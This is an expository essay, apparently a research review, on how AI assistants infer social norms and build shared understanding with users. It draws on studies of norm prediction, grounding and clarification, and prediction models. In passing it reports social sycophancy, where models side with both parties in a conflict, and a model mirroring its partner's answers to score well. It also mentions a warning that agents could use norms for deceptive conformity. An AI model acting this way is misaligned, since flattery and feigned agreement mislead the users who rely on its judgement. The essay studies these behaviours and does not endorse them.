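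Leibo and colleagues (2024) would dispute the part about the robot. They point out that a system built on a language model already has much common sense about such things and can follow an instruction to behave as a human janitor would. But the office norm about late reports is unlikely to be part of common sense, and it may have changed last month, after a manager complained about emailed excuses.

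An audience member asked Hadfield whether individuals already have a mental picture of their institutions, which developers could extract by training on people's preferences. Hadfield agreed that they do, but said the picture goes out of date. For instance, norms for wearing masks changed quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, so an agent that had learned them once would have needed to keep observing what people did.

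Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell develop the argument in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. They distinguish this ability from normative compliance, which is actually following the community's rules. They argue that no list of instructions could replace competence, because nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet, and because norms and laws have gaps that institutions fill as cases arise.

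Another questioner worried that institutions could drift away from human interests once AI agents mediate them. Hadfield answered that following an institution is different from having a say in it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes that distinction harder to maintain, because it also proposes that AI agents help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with a company that flouts the law. If sanctions sustain norms, whoever imposes the sanctions helps decide what the norms are. An assistant that drafts reprimands for thousands of managers could influence what counts as a serious lapse, even without a formal say in the rules.

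Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards can also stabilise harmful behaviour. An office may well expect employees to grovel, for example. The essay draws on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who asks what deserves blame, which may differ from what will attract it. This gives an assistant some room to recommend a dignified reply in such an office. It also brings back the need to judge what deserves blame, which the assistant cannot do just by observing who gets into trouble.

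### Predicting the average judgement

Both accounts require an assistant to predict what other people will find appropriate. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 behaviours, such as crying, reading or arguing, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants, all in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

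The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. They queried each model five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They scored each participant and model by the average distance between its ratings and the group's average ratings for the same scenarios. People could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also scored the models after rounding.

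| Model | Average error with decimals | Average error after rounding | Participants outperformed with decimals | Participants outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Before rounding, GPT-4.5's figures were closer to the average judgement than any of the 555 participants'. After rounding, which makes the comparison fairer, they were closer than those of 553 participants. The three models released later did slightly worse, but each was closer than at least 96 per cent of participants.

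By another measure, GPT-5's estimates followed the averages most closely, accounting for 91 per cent of their variance compared with 89 per cent for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at ranking the scenarios but worse at estimating where each fell on the scale. An assistant choosing between an apology and an explanation needs only the ranking, but to decide whether either is acceptable, it also needs to know where they fall on the scale.

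The models' errors were larger than noise in the human averages can explain. Those averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, so even a perfect forecast of national opinion would have missed them by about a quarter of a point.

A serious objection is that the models estimated an average, while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with swearing in a bar might answer 8 while knowing that most people would say 5, and the scoring would count that as a three-point error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness are mainly reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible for many of the scenarios, but their data cannot show how often it was true.

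A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, largely avoids the problem of comparing models' estimates with people's own opinions. It asked 320 people to estimate the population's average and compared them with six models on the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme, right-or-wrong answers even when asked about the average, so their errors did not come only from holding different opinions.

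But the models made similar mistakes from run to run and even from one model to another, so averaging several models' estimates helped little. People's mistakes varied more from person to person and largely cancelled out in a group. Because people and models also erred in different ways, combining their estimates worked substantially better than using either alone.

A standard formula shows why. If *n* estimates have errors of typical size *σ*, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

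*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

In Strimling and colleagues' study, the correlations between the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. If the models' errors were equally large, averaging all four models' answers would reduce the typical error by 21 per cent, and adding more similar models could reduce it by no more than 30 per cent. Averaging the answers of 25 people whose errors were equally large but unrelated would reduce the typical error by 80 per cent. A user who doubts the assistant's advice about the apology would probably learn more from asking a colleague than from asking a second assistant.

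Some of the shared errors look like misreadings of the situation. Participants gave "read in church" an average rating of 6.43, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured hymns and scripture, while the models pictured someone reading a book privately. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.00, perhaps because a mumble is the most considerate way to speak during a film, while GPT-4.5 estimated 1.27. If these explanations are right, the models may have known the norms but applied them to the wrong scene. When two parties disagree about the right response, they may have read the situation differently.

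### From a national average to one office

A model can estimate the national average accurately and still be wrong about every office. Suppose half of all offices rate a written explanation before a meeting at 9 and the other half rate it at 3. A model that estimates 6 has no error on the kind of test that Strimling and colleagues used, but it is three points off in every office.

In smaller groups, the right response depends more on the group's own history. In their 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for standards that hold among strangers. They treat family and friends separately, because what is appropriate among them depends on what has happened between them, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. One person can change such an arrangement, but changing how strangers treat one another takes collective action. A small office is somewhere in between. The user's supervisor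 may accept late reports from people who warn her in advance because one trusted employee started giving her such warnings years ago.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) is an early test of whether AI agents can learn a group's norms from experience. Three agents discussed difficult exam questions. Two followed a hidden norm, and the third, a newcomer, had to discover it. The study used 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so the newcomer could not have known them from training. When it broke the norm, the others replied only "No response", so it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

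A newcomer given a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on a leading model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that analyzed the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's draft to fit. This helped considerably, but the benefit varied with the type of norm and the model.

The agents were also poor at telling norms from habits. In another experiment, the other agents had personal quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied those too. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component inferred a rule that also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only quirks. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The agents did not become more selective when the researchers limited replies to 200 words and gave the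 others quirks that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. They became less accurate and followed the real norm less often.

These results count against the conjecture that newcomers will adopt existing norms, at least for agents of this kind. A system that continues whatever pattern it has seen will copy a colleague's quirk as readily as a rule, unless it gives special weight to what the group punishes. Even the components designed to attend to sanctions copied quirks, though less often. Similarly, an assistant that can read the office's email might infer from two people's long apologies that everyone has to apologise at length.

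*NormGym* (2026), a test of how language-model agents learn the norms of unfamiliar communities, found that the agents learned from their own violations but not from seeing other agents follow or break the rules. Training them to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, improved their overall competence somewhat but did little for their ability to learn from others. In the office, such an assistant would have to send the wrong kind of apology itself to learn that it was wrong, while a new employee could learn this by watching a colleague send one.

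Ordinary work is easier than both experiments in one respect, because office norms usually resemble those in a model's training data and colleagues say more than "No response". But it is also harder, because colleagues are rarely as consistent as the agents in Wynn et al., which enforced one rule every time.

Larger groups differ as well, so the high scores may not carry over to other countries. The 555 scenarios measured American opinion, and the instructions told the models so. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that, in a test comparing countries, language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimated those of people elsewhere. This is only indirect evidence about emails, because moral concerns are not the same as everyday manners, but it suggests that telling an assistant the supervisor's nationality may not be enough to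 correct its advice and could even lead it to apply a stereotype.

### Knowing a norm and following it

In the studies of the 555 scenarios, models answered with a number. They lost nothing by answering correctly and didn't have to act on their answers. People often know a norm and break it, and both theories allow for this. In the rational-choice account, the benefits of breaking a norm can outweigh the drawbacks. Leibo and colleagues describe someone who feels obliged to give money to relieve distant poverty, reflects that richer people give nothing, and decides that there is no obligation.

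A model can also judge an action much as people do and still misjudge how people would or should respond to it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested how models expect people to react to norm violations. Apart from Claude, the closed-source models rated the violations much as people did. Yet the models overpredicted how often observers would intervene, and when asked what observers should do, they endorsed more confrontational responses than people did. An assistant with this bias might agree with the user that the late report was a minor lapse, then prepare them for a severe reprimand. If the user were the one wronged, it might suggest a complaint where most people would let the matter go.

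Leibo and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit norms, which suggests another way that behaviour can differ from knowledge. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law, as a rule. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, guides behaviour even though no one can state it precisely. In a language model, an explicit norm corresponds to an instruction in the conversation, and an implicit norm corresponds to what the network learned in training. Leibo and colleagues argue that behaviour usually follows the implicit norm when the two conflict, and they compare this with the finding that training changes a model's behaviour more reliably than instructions do.

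If that is right, telling the assistant "We never apologise in writing here" may not be enough. The assistant could repeat the rule when asked and still open its next draft with "I'm so sorry", because so many of the emails it learned from begin that way. In AgentVISS, the test based on *Friends*, models similarly described a character's expression well but failed to use it in conversation.

Wynn and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this gap but don't isolate it. Some of the descriptions their agents inferred contained the true norm, yet the agents still behaved wrongly. But those descriptions usually contained quirks as well, so an agent that copied a quirk may have been following its own mistaken idea of the norm. A cleaner test would first establish that a model can state the norm and nothing else, then give it a task in which following the norm has a drawback, such as a shorter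 answer or a less satisfied user.

Understanding a norm without following it also carries a risk. An assistant that can predict exactly what the supervisor will tolerate could help the user meet the norm, or only appear to meet it with an apology that admits nothing. Wynn and colleagues warn that agents able to adopt a group's conventions smoothly could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier.

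## Checking and correcting a reading in conversation

Matching readings can become a shared reading only if each side has evidence of how the other reads the situation. A sober draft alone doesn't provide that evidence, since the assistant may write that way to every supervisor. In a chat, most of the evidence has to come from what the two of them write.

### Common ground and the regress

In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's influential definition, a proposition is common ground when everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting something is weaker than believing it. The user might write, "Let's treat it as a scheduling question for now," while both sides suspect a rebuke. It then becomes common ground that the talk is about scheduling, even though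 neither reads the message that way. Unlike common ground, a shared reading requires both parties to actually hold the reading, but it doesn't require the endless further levels of belief.

Exchanging messages can't establish every level of knowledge covered by the "and so on" in Stalnaker's definition, because each message adds one level of "I know that you know" and leaves the next one open. When the user mentions the late report, the assistant knows about it. When the assistant acknowledges it, the user knows that the assistant knows. But the assistant can't yet tell whether the user has read the acknowledgement, and a message confirming that would raise the same doubt about whether it had been read.

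People nevertheless talk about "the report" without any such exchange. In 1981 Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall explained that people use shortcuts to do this. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises these shortcuts. People take something as mutually known if, for instance, it is in front of them both, one of them has just said it to the other, or they belong to a community whose members all know it. A chat transcript offers the second kind. Both sides can consult the user's sentence about Friday, so the user can reasonably treat it as known.

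In 1991 Clark and Susan Brennan proposed that people don't aim for complete mutual knowledge. They carry on once they have enough evidence of understanding for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan called this standard the grounding criterion, and it varies widely. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast air traffic controllers, who need perfect accuracy, with strangers passing the time in a checkout queue, who need only polite engagement. Abbaschian (2026) uses a similar idea to define misunderstanding in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. A difference in meaning counts only if it is large enough to affect what people do.

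Clark and Brennan also held that people try to keep their combined effort low. It often takes less work to offer a rough version and let the other person correct it than to compose a perfect message. In research that Poelitz and colleagues review, speakers started with minimal descriptions and relied on feedback to fix them. The supervisor may have done the same with five words, expecting the user to ask if anything was unclear.

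### From proposal to repair

Grounding is the process of reaching that standard. In the running example, the assistant might begin by proposing a reading. It writes that the supervisor seems to want to find a time, and offers the cheerful draft. The user could say thanks and send it, which would end the conversation with the two readings still different.

Instead, the user asks whether the supervisor sounds annoyed. The assistant answers that the wording is curt but that it knows of no reason for annoyance. The user can now see what the assistant is missing and corrects its reading by explaining that Friday's report is late and the message is probably about that. The assistant acknowledges the correction and writes a new draft that confirms a time and drops the exclamation mark.

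A reply of "Understood" would have been weak evidence that the repair had worked, since a system can say that whatever it does with the correction. The new draft is better evidence because its tone has changed to suit the late report. If the user then replies, "Yes, that's what I'm worried about," the user and the system each have evidence of how the other reads the situation, and the reading is shared.

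The assistant could also have asked, unprompted, whether anything was outstanding between the user and the supervisor, or put one line above its first draft: "I've taken this as a request to find a time." Such a line takes a second or two to read and makes a wrong assumption easy to correct.

All of this depends on somebody noticing a problem. People talking to each other are good at this, and Abbaschian cites research in which someone started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. But a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, also cited by Abbaschian, found that people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. A user who dislikes the cheerful draft may rewrite it without telling the assistant. The email will be fine, but the assistant will still assume the talk is routine when the user asks for help with the next message.

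Repair gets harder when messages pass through several systems. The supervisor might have told an assistant, "Find a time to talk to them tomorrow," and that assistant might have shortened this to "We need to talk tomorrow." The user could then infer nothing about the supervisor's mood from the curtness, but neither the user nor the user's assistant would have any reason to suspect that the message had been shortened. Abbaschian's own example is a chain of four such exchanges between a head of state and a defence ministry, in which an ambiguous instruction becomes an order because nobody has a chance to question it.

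### How often language models check

In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported that language models produced few of the acts people use to ground a conversation, and tended to respond as if they had understood. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in real use. They compared logs from two services that ran on OpenAI's models with dialogues in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

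| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely to start a clarification than the humans using them. Human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models, but their users seldom had to correct them. The human dialogues were mostly about bookings and travel information, where people's needs are easier to guess, and Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences in the tasks make direct comparison difficult. Still, the figures suggest that the models' problem was more a failure to ask extra questions when requests were less clear than a low rate of questions overall.

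Corrections also tended to come in clusters. On one of the services, 12 per cent of users' first turns in the analysis signalled a misunderstanding, but the figure was 30 per cent for turns that came right after such a signal. On the other service, the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. An early failure may cause later ones, or a difficult request may cause them all. The logs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

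To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. Some requests are complete, and the model should answer them. For others it should ask a question, as when a person wants to know what to do about a friend who won't help. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96 per cent of the complete requests but only 2 per cent of the rest.

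The researchers took the expected answers from a small model they had trained to predict how a user would continue, given only the request. The model was only moderately accurate, at 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers kept only requests it had predicted correctly. When a similar predictor controlled when Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, asked questions, Llama's score rose to 54 per cent. Even a small model can therefore produce questions if something else controls when it asks. RIFTS doesn't measure the quality of the questions, and newer models may ask more often.

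### Puzzles with and without a shared view

Logs record how often people correct a model, but not whether the two sides end up with the same understanding. Researchers test that with tasks in which a misunderstanding produces a visible error.

Poelitz and colleagues adapted a puzzle from research on human pairs. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has to build it from a set of 24, many of them similar. They communicate by text. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's progress after each move.

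Pairs with this shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. Human pairs in earlier studies had also done better with a shared view, and had compensated for its absence by talking and checking more. But the pairs with GPT-4.1 who lacked the shared view used about as many words as those who had it, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition.

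Judging from the transcripts, people may have stopped checking because it didn't help much. When one person placed a piece and asked whether it was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the model placed the same piece the wrong way round again, and the person had to repeat the correction.

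The people and the model arrived at a common vocabulary, but the people did most of the adapting. The model had access to code numbers for the pieces, and after it mentioned them, some people began to write things like "ID16" instead of describing a pattern. The model kept giving long descriptions alongside the numbers.

### Human and model pairs

In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from 16 and arrange them. Each pair did this for four rounds with the same baskets. The 89 pairs included two people, two AIs, or one of each, with the AI as either director or matcher. The AI was always GPT-5.2.

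| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person | Model | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (could be chance) |
| Model | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

Pairs of people settled on short names. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket and by the third round was calling it the "scary rodent". On average, people used about 75 fewer words with each round, while their accuracy rose. Pairs of models started with about three times as many words as people and didn't cut down in later rounds. Models acting as matchers often repeated an entire description to confirm it, whether or not anyone needed the confirmation.

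Accuracy declined most steeply when a model described the baskets and a person matched them. Some of these people asked clarifying questions at first, then appeared to give up. The model also introduced new wording for baskets that the pair had already matched, and sometimes described baskets in the wrong order. The wrong order would cause errors even if the person understood every description perfectly, so the fall in accuracy overstates the failure of grounding.

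Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground", but their follow-up tests suggest that the decline in accuracy is less fundamental than it looked. In the main experiment, they turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick, and pairs of models scored 77 per cent in the fourth round. With reasoning on, pairs scored between 92 and 100 per cent. The researchers ran each setting only once or twice, so these scores are rough. But the dialogues remained long and repetitive, which supports the conclusion that the models weren't using their shared history to communicate more efficiently.

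### From baskets to rebukes

Both tasks test reference (picking out the object the other person has in mind) rather than social meaning. A basket is either right or wrong, and the researcher knows which. The user and the assistant can easily agree on which message they are discussing, but they also have to agree on what it means, which the supervisor may not have decided yet.

The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant will misread a message. Some of the models' errors in the puzzles may come from difficulty telling one woven basket from another by sight, which reading an email doesn't require.

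The grounding failures probably carry over better. A model that ignores a request for confirmation, or loses a correction by the next task, could do the same with "No, this is about Friday." The effect of the shared view may carry over too, and the social case looks worse in this respect. An assistant with access to the project calendar shares part of the user's view, but the calendar doesn't show how the supervisor feels about the delay. Much of a social situation resembles the condition without a shared view, in which errors stay hidden and the pairs with GPT-4.1 checked less.

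### Negotiating what something means to the user

Other researchers have studied conversations about a person's reasons and values, which a shared picture can't show. Pei-Yu Chen's *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2026) develops "alignment dialogues" for systems that help people keep to health goals such as exercising more. When someone doesn't follow the advice, the system asks why and uses the answer to update its model of that person during the conversation. The person might have no time, or might value an evening with friends more than an hour at the gym, and each reason calls for different support.

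In Chen's focus groups, questions that probed participants' values often made them feel judged or guilty. Participants found it annoying or passive-aggressive when the system named a value outright. If an assistant heard about the late report and asked, "Is punctuality important to you?", the user would probably react similarly, even if the assistant needed the information.

Chen then compared kinds of question in a larger experiment. People felt that they gave a more complete account when they answered open questions, but they found these questions more mentally demanding and the experience worse. Multiple-choice questions were easier to answer, though they may limit how much the system learns.

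*What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) looks at conversations in which a chatbot also proposes meanings. In the first study, 20 people planned a "good activity" for a friend's last day in San Francisco. A scripted chatbot suggested that "good" meant "thrilling", and 15 people agreed. It then mentioned that the friend's social media showed that the friend was a keen amateur baker, and that a local bakery was offering a class. Twelve of the 15 switched to the class.

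Habibi and colleagues take this as evidence that people revise meanings when a chatbot introduces social context, but much of it has a simpler explanation. If "good" meant "what my friend would enjoy" all along, these people kept their meaning and learned a new fact about the friend. The second task also supports this explanation. All 20 people disagreed when the chatbot proposed that a memorable party was a crowded one, but 16 took account of a relative's taste for small gatherings once the chatbot reported it. They accepted information about someone they knew more readily than they accepted a definition, although the chatbot was their only source for that information. An assistant that remarked, "Your supervisor writes to everyone like this," might change the user's reading just as easily, so the remark would need to be true.

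In the second study, 16 people talked more freely with a language model. The model asked what they meant by a good activity or a memorable party, raised a conflict with someone close to them, suggested ways to reconcile the two, and summed up the agreed meaning. Misreadings often appeared in this summary, when it left out or changed what the person had said. Four of the 11 people who completed the final survey felt the model had failed to understand what they meant. One participant called its repeated proposals "forcing", and another called the model "assertive".

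An assistant that remembers past conversations could also carry a bad summary forward. Ueno (2026), in *Private Etymology*, proposes a safeguard for expressions that take on a special meaning between a person and an AI system. The system would record who proposed the meaning, whether the other side accepted it, and any later corrections. In Ueno's prototype, a language model classifies the evidence in the conversation, but fixed program code controls updates to the stored meaning, so the model can't make a meaning shared merely by proposing it. If the user once joked about "a Friday talk", the assistant would need some sign of agreement before treating the phrase as their shared term for a reprimand. Ueno has not yet tested whether this helps people.

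### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that checked every reading would soon be tiresome. Under the first section's scores for the cheerful and sober replies, a truthful answer about whether a rebuke is coming is worth the smaller of 7*p* and 1 − *p* points, where *p* is the probability that the assistant gives to a rebuke. The value peaks at 7/8 of a point when *p* is one in eight, where the two replies have equal expected scores. It shrinks towards zero as the assistant becomes sure either way, because the answer is then unlikely to change the draft.

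Chen's results imply that the form of a question affects both what it costs and what it reveals. To put invented numbers on this, let a short list of options take 0.1 off the score and an open question 0.5. The open question always gets a full answer, worth *V*. The list gets one four times in five and otherwise reveals nothing. The net gains are then:

List of options: 0.8*V* − 0.1

Open question: *V* − 0.5

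The open question is better only if *V* is greater than 2, which is more than any answer could be worth for this email. At *p* = 0.05, where *V* is 0.35, the list is still worth offering but the open question isn't worth asking. If the user were preparing for a disciplinary hearing with five times as much at stake, *V* could reach about 4.4, and an open question would often be better.

In general, an assistant should ask when the answer could change what it does and the improvement outweighs the bother. Some of the bother is hard to measure, such as the guilt Chen's participants described. Shaikh and colleagues add that clarifying questions can lead people to disclose sensitive information they hadn't meant to share. For the supervisor's message, the assistant could ask whether the talk might be about missed work, a disagreement or something else. The user could answer in a word or two and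 keep the details private.

### Feeling understood

A user may stop checking because the assistant already seems to understand. In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) studied what gives people this impression. They asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste an excerpt from a successful or unsuccessful conversation and explain how their understanding of the situation had seemed similar to or different from the AI's.

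Liang and Banks sorted the answers into eight themes. Five appeared in accounts of both similar and different understanding: whether the AI grasped the user's words and intentions, worked towards the same goals, kept the conversation flowing, produced satisfying results and took account of the context. The other three appeared only when people described a difference: a lack of human-like abilities, technical limits and suspicion about the answers.

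The cheerful draft would do well on most of these themes. It uses the user's words correctly and fits their stated goal, and the assistant produces it without fuss. Only the theme of context would reveal the problem, and a user who has forgotten that the assistant doesn't know about Friday may not think to question it.

Liang and Banks argue that the perception of shared understanding is probably more important socially than whether the AI actually has it. That may be true of how people feel about a conversation, but feeling understood is a poor guide to whether they should send the email. The survey collected impressions without measuring whether the readings matched, so it can't show how often the feeling is mistaken. A researcher could find out by asking people how well an agent understood them and then scoring the match itself, for instance with the Tacit Understanding Index.

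### Agreeing too readily

An assistant can also produce agreement by adopting whatever account the user gives. Suppose the user writes that the supervisor is a bully who picks on people for no reason, and the assistant replies that this sounds very unfair. Their readings appear to match, but if the assistant would have sympathised with any complaint, its agreement gives the user no reason to be more confident in their own reading.

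Bayes' rule shows how weak such agreement can be as evidence. If an assistant sides with the user in 90 per cent of cases in which the supervisor is unfair and in 80 per cent of cases in which the supervisor is fair, its agreement multiplies the odds of unfairness by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If it sided with the user in only 20 per cent of cases in which the supervisor is fair, its agreement would multiply the odds by 4.5.

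Researchers call the tendency to flatter or side with users in personal matters social sycophancy. It can be hard to recognise in a single conversation, because an assistant should accept much of what its user reports about events it didn't witness. A better test is to give a model the same conflict from each side. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that models often told both sides that they were not in the wrong. In later experiments by the same group, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, so a user can feel understood because the model deferred to them.

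A game with known answers makes such copying easier to detect. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss photographs and work out which of them both players could see. Each player labelled three photographs as common or different. When the correct labels were the same for both players, a player could score well by copying the other's guesses without understanding anything. Human pairs scored almost the same whether or not the correct labels matched, differing by only 0.06 points. Of the three models tested, GPT-4.1 gained the most when the labels matched, which Imai and colleagues attribute to its mirroring its partner. GPT-4.1 also came closest to the human score overall, with 15.0 points out of 18 against 16.6 for human pairs.

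No one can look up the correct reading of a quarrel at work, so a user has to judge the assistant's reading by other signs. One is whether the assistant ever mentions a fact that counts against the user's account. If it accepts the user's description of the supervisor's manner but also points out that the report was due on Friday, the user has some reason to think that its agreement depends on the evidence.

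### What a machine has to go on

Some critics doubt that any amount of checking could produce a shared reading between a person and a machine. In 1987 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman based a lasting version of this objection on a study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could register only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button. It couldn't detect what the users said to each other, where they looked or how puzzled they seemed. When a user's mistake resembled a valid step, the machine continued as if the user had done the right thing.

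Suchman worked in the tradition of ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday activities and make their own actions intelligible to others. On this view, those methods draw on whatever the setting provides, and no designer can list all of it beforehand. Later ethnomethodologists have raised a similar concern that conversational systems can produce a fitting turn without taking part in the activity it belongs to.

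A standard reply is that people have no deeper access to one another either. Ivarsson, in *Common understanding between humans and machines*, gives the example of someone who walks into a hot room and asks, "Is it warm here?" If another person opens a window, the speaker has all the evidence of shared understanding they need, without looking inside the other person's head. By this account, a person and a machine that responds appropriately can share an understanding for as long as their actions stay coordinated.

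Ivarsson also reports an objection from ordinary language philosophy, which examines how people normally use words. We don't credit a recording with musical skill, however much it sounds like an orchestra, because skill belongs to living beings, and the same may be true of understanding. Unlike a recording, though, an assistant can change its draft when the user objects. Whatever we call this ability, the user can still find out whether the assistant's reading matches their own.

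Coordinated conduct is convincing evidence of a shared reading only if it continues for more than one turn. The cheerful draft would seem fitting until the supervisor wrote, "Bring the project file." Agreement that lasts through several such developments is much better evidence than one fitting reply.

Suchman's point then matters in practice for what an assistant can learn in time. A language model can use anything the user types, which is far more than the photocopier could register, but it can't see the user reread the supervisor's message four times or hesitate over the draft before sending it. A colleague at the next desk might notice and ask what was wrong. The assistant will find out only if it asks or the user mentions the worry.

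## How shared readings help people and AI systems predict each other

A user who can guess what an assistant will write knows when a glance at the draft is enough. The assistant also has to guess what the user wants, because a request like "draft a reply" leaves most of it out. Each guess depends on how the other party reads the situation.

### From a reading to a prediction

To predict someone's action, list the readings they might hold, estimate how likely each one is, and ask what they would do under each. If *a* is an action and *r* a reading, then:

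P(*a*) = Σ P(*r*) × P(*a* | *r*)

The sum is over all readings. P(*r*) is the probability that the person or system holds reading *r*, and P(*a* | *r*) is their rule of action, which gives the probability that they take action *a* if they hold that reading.

Suppose the user and the assistant follow the same rule for the supervisor's message. They apologise with probability 0.9 if they take the supervisor to be displeased, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the user put the chance of displeasure at 0.75 and the assistant put it at 2/11. A user who assumes that the assistant sees what they see will expect an apology with probability

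0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

but the assistant will draft one with probability

2/11 × 0.9 + 9/11 × 0.1 = 2.7/11, or about 0.25.

The user may conclude that the assistant has bad manners, although its manners are the same as the user's.

The gap of 0.45 is the difference between the two readings (0.57) multiplied by how much the reading changes the action (0.8). If either factor is small, the prediction will be nearly right. Both parties would confirm a meeting time whatever the supervisor's mood, so the user can predict that part of the draft without knowing how the assistant read the message.

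A user can predict the assistant well without sharing its reading, as long as they have a correct idea of what that reading is. For example, a user who remembers that the assistant knows nothing about Friday can put 2/11 into the formula and get the right answer. A shared reading makes this easier because each party can consult their own reading and has grounds for using it to predict the other. Without those grounds, a user can predict wrongly even when the readings match. If the assistant has seen the late report in the project calendar and the user doesn't know it has, the user will expect an apology with probability 0.25 when the true probability is 0.70.

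The formula also assumes that the assistant picks one reading before it writes, and picks each reading as often as its probabilities suggest. With the first section's scores, the sober reply beats the cheerful one whenever the chance of a rebuke is above 1/8. An assistant that weighed both readings and put that chance at 2/11 would therefore choose the sober reply every time. To predict its reply, the user only needs to know whether its estimate is above 1/8.

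### What people leave out when they plan

An assistant that tries to work out a user's wishes from their behaviour has a further difficulty, because people don't act on everything they know. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people plan with a construal, a simplified model of the situation that leaves out some causes and effects. Someone dragging a coffee table across a living room might think about how the table will move and ignore the couch behind them. Their plan would work if the couch weren't there, but as it is they back into it.

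The theory, called value-guided construal, therefore judges a construal by how well the resulting plan works in the real situation, minus the mental effort of using it:

VOR(*c*) = U(*π_c*) − C(*c*)

VOR stands for the value of representation. *π_c* is the best plan according to construal *c*, U(*π_c*) is what that plan achieves in reality, and C(*c*) is the number of causes and effects in the construal.

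For example, the user could consider three things when planning a reply: the late report, the supervisor's full diary and the location of the meeting room. Suppose a reply planned around the report alone would score 5. Adding the diary raises the score to 7, because the user then offers an early slot, and adding the room changes nothing. If we subtract one point of effort for each item considered, the three construals are worth 4, 5 and 4. The user should therefore think about the report and the diary and ignore the room, even though they know where it is.

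Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a screen. Participants could see every obstacle and had to move a dot to a goal. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that an ideal planner would include.

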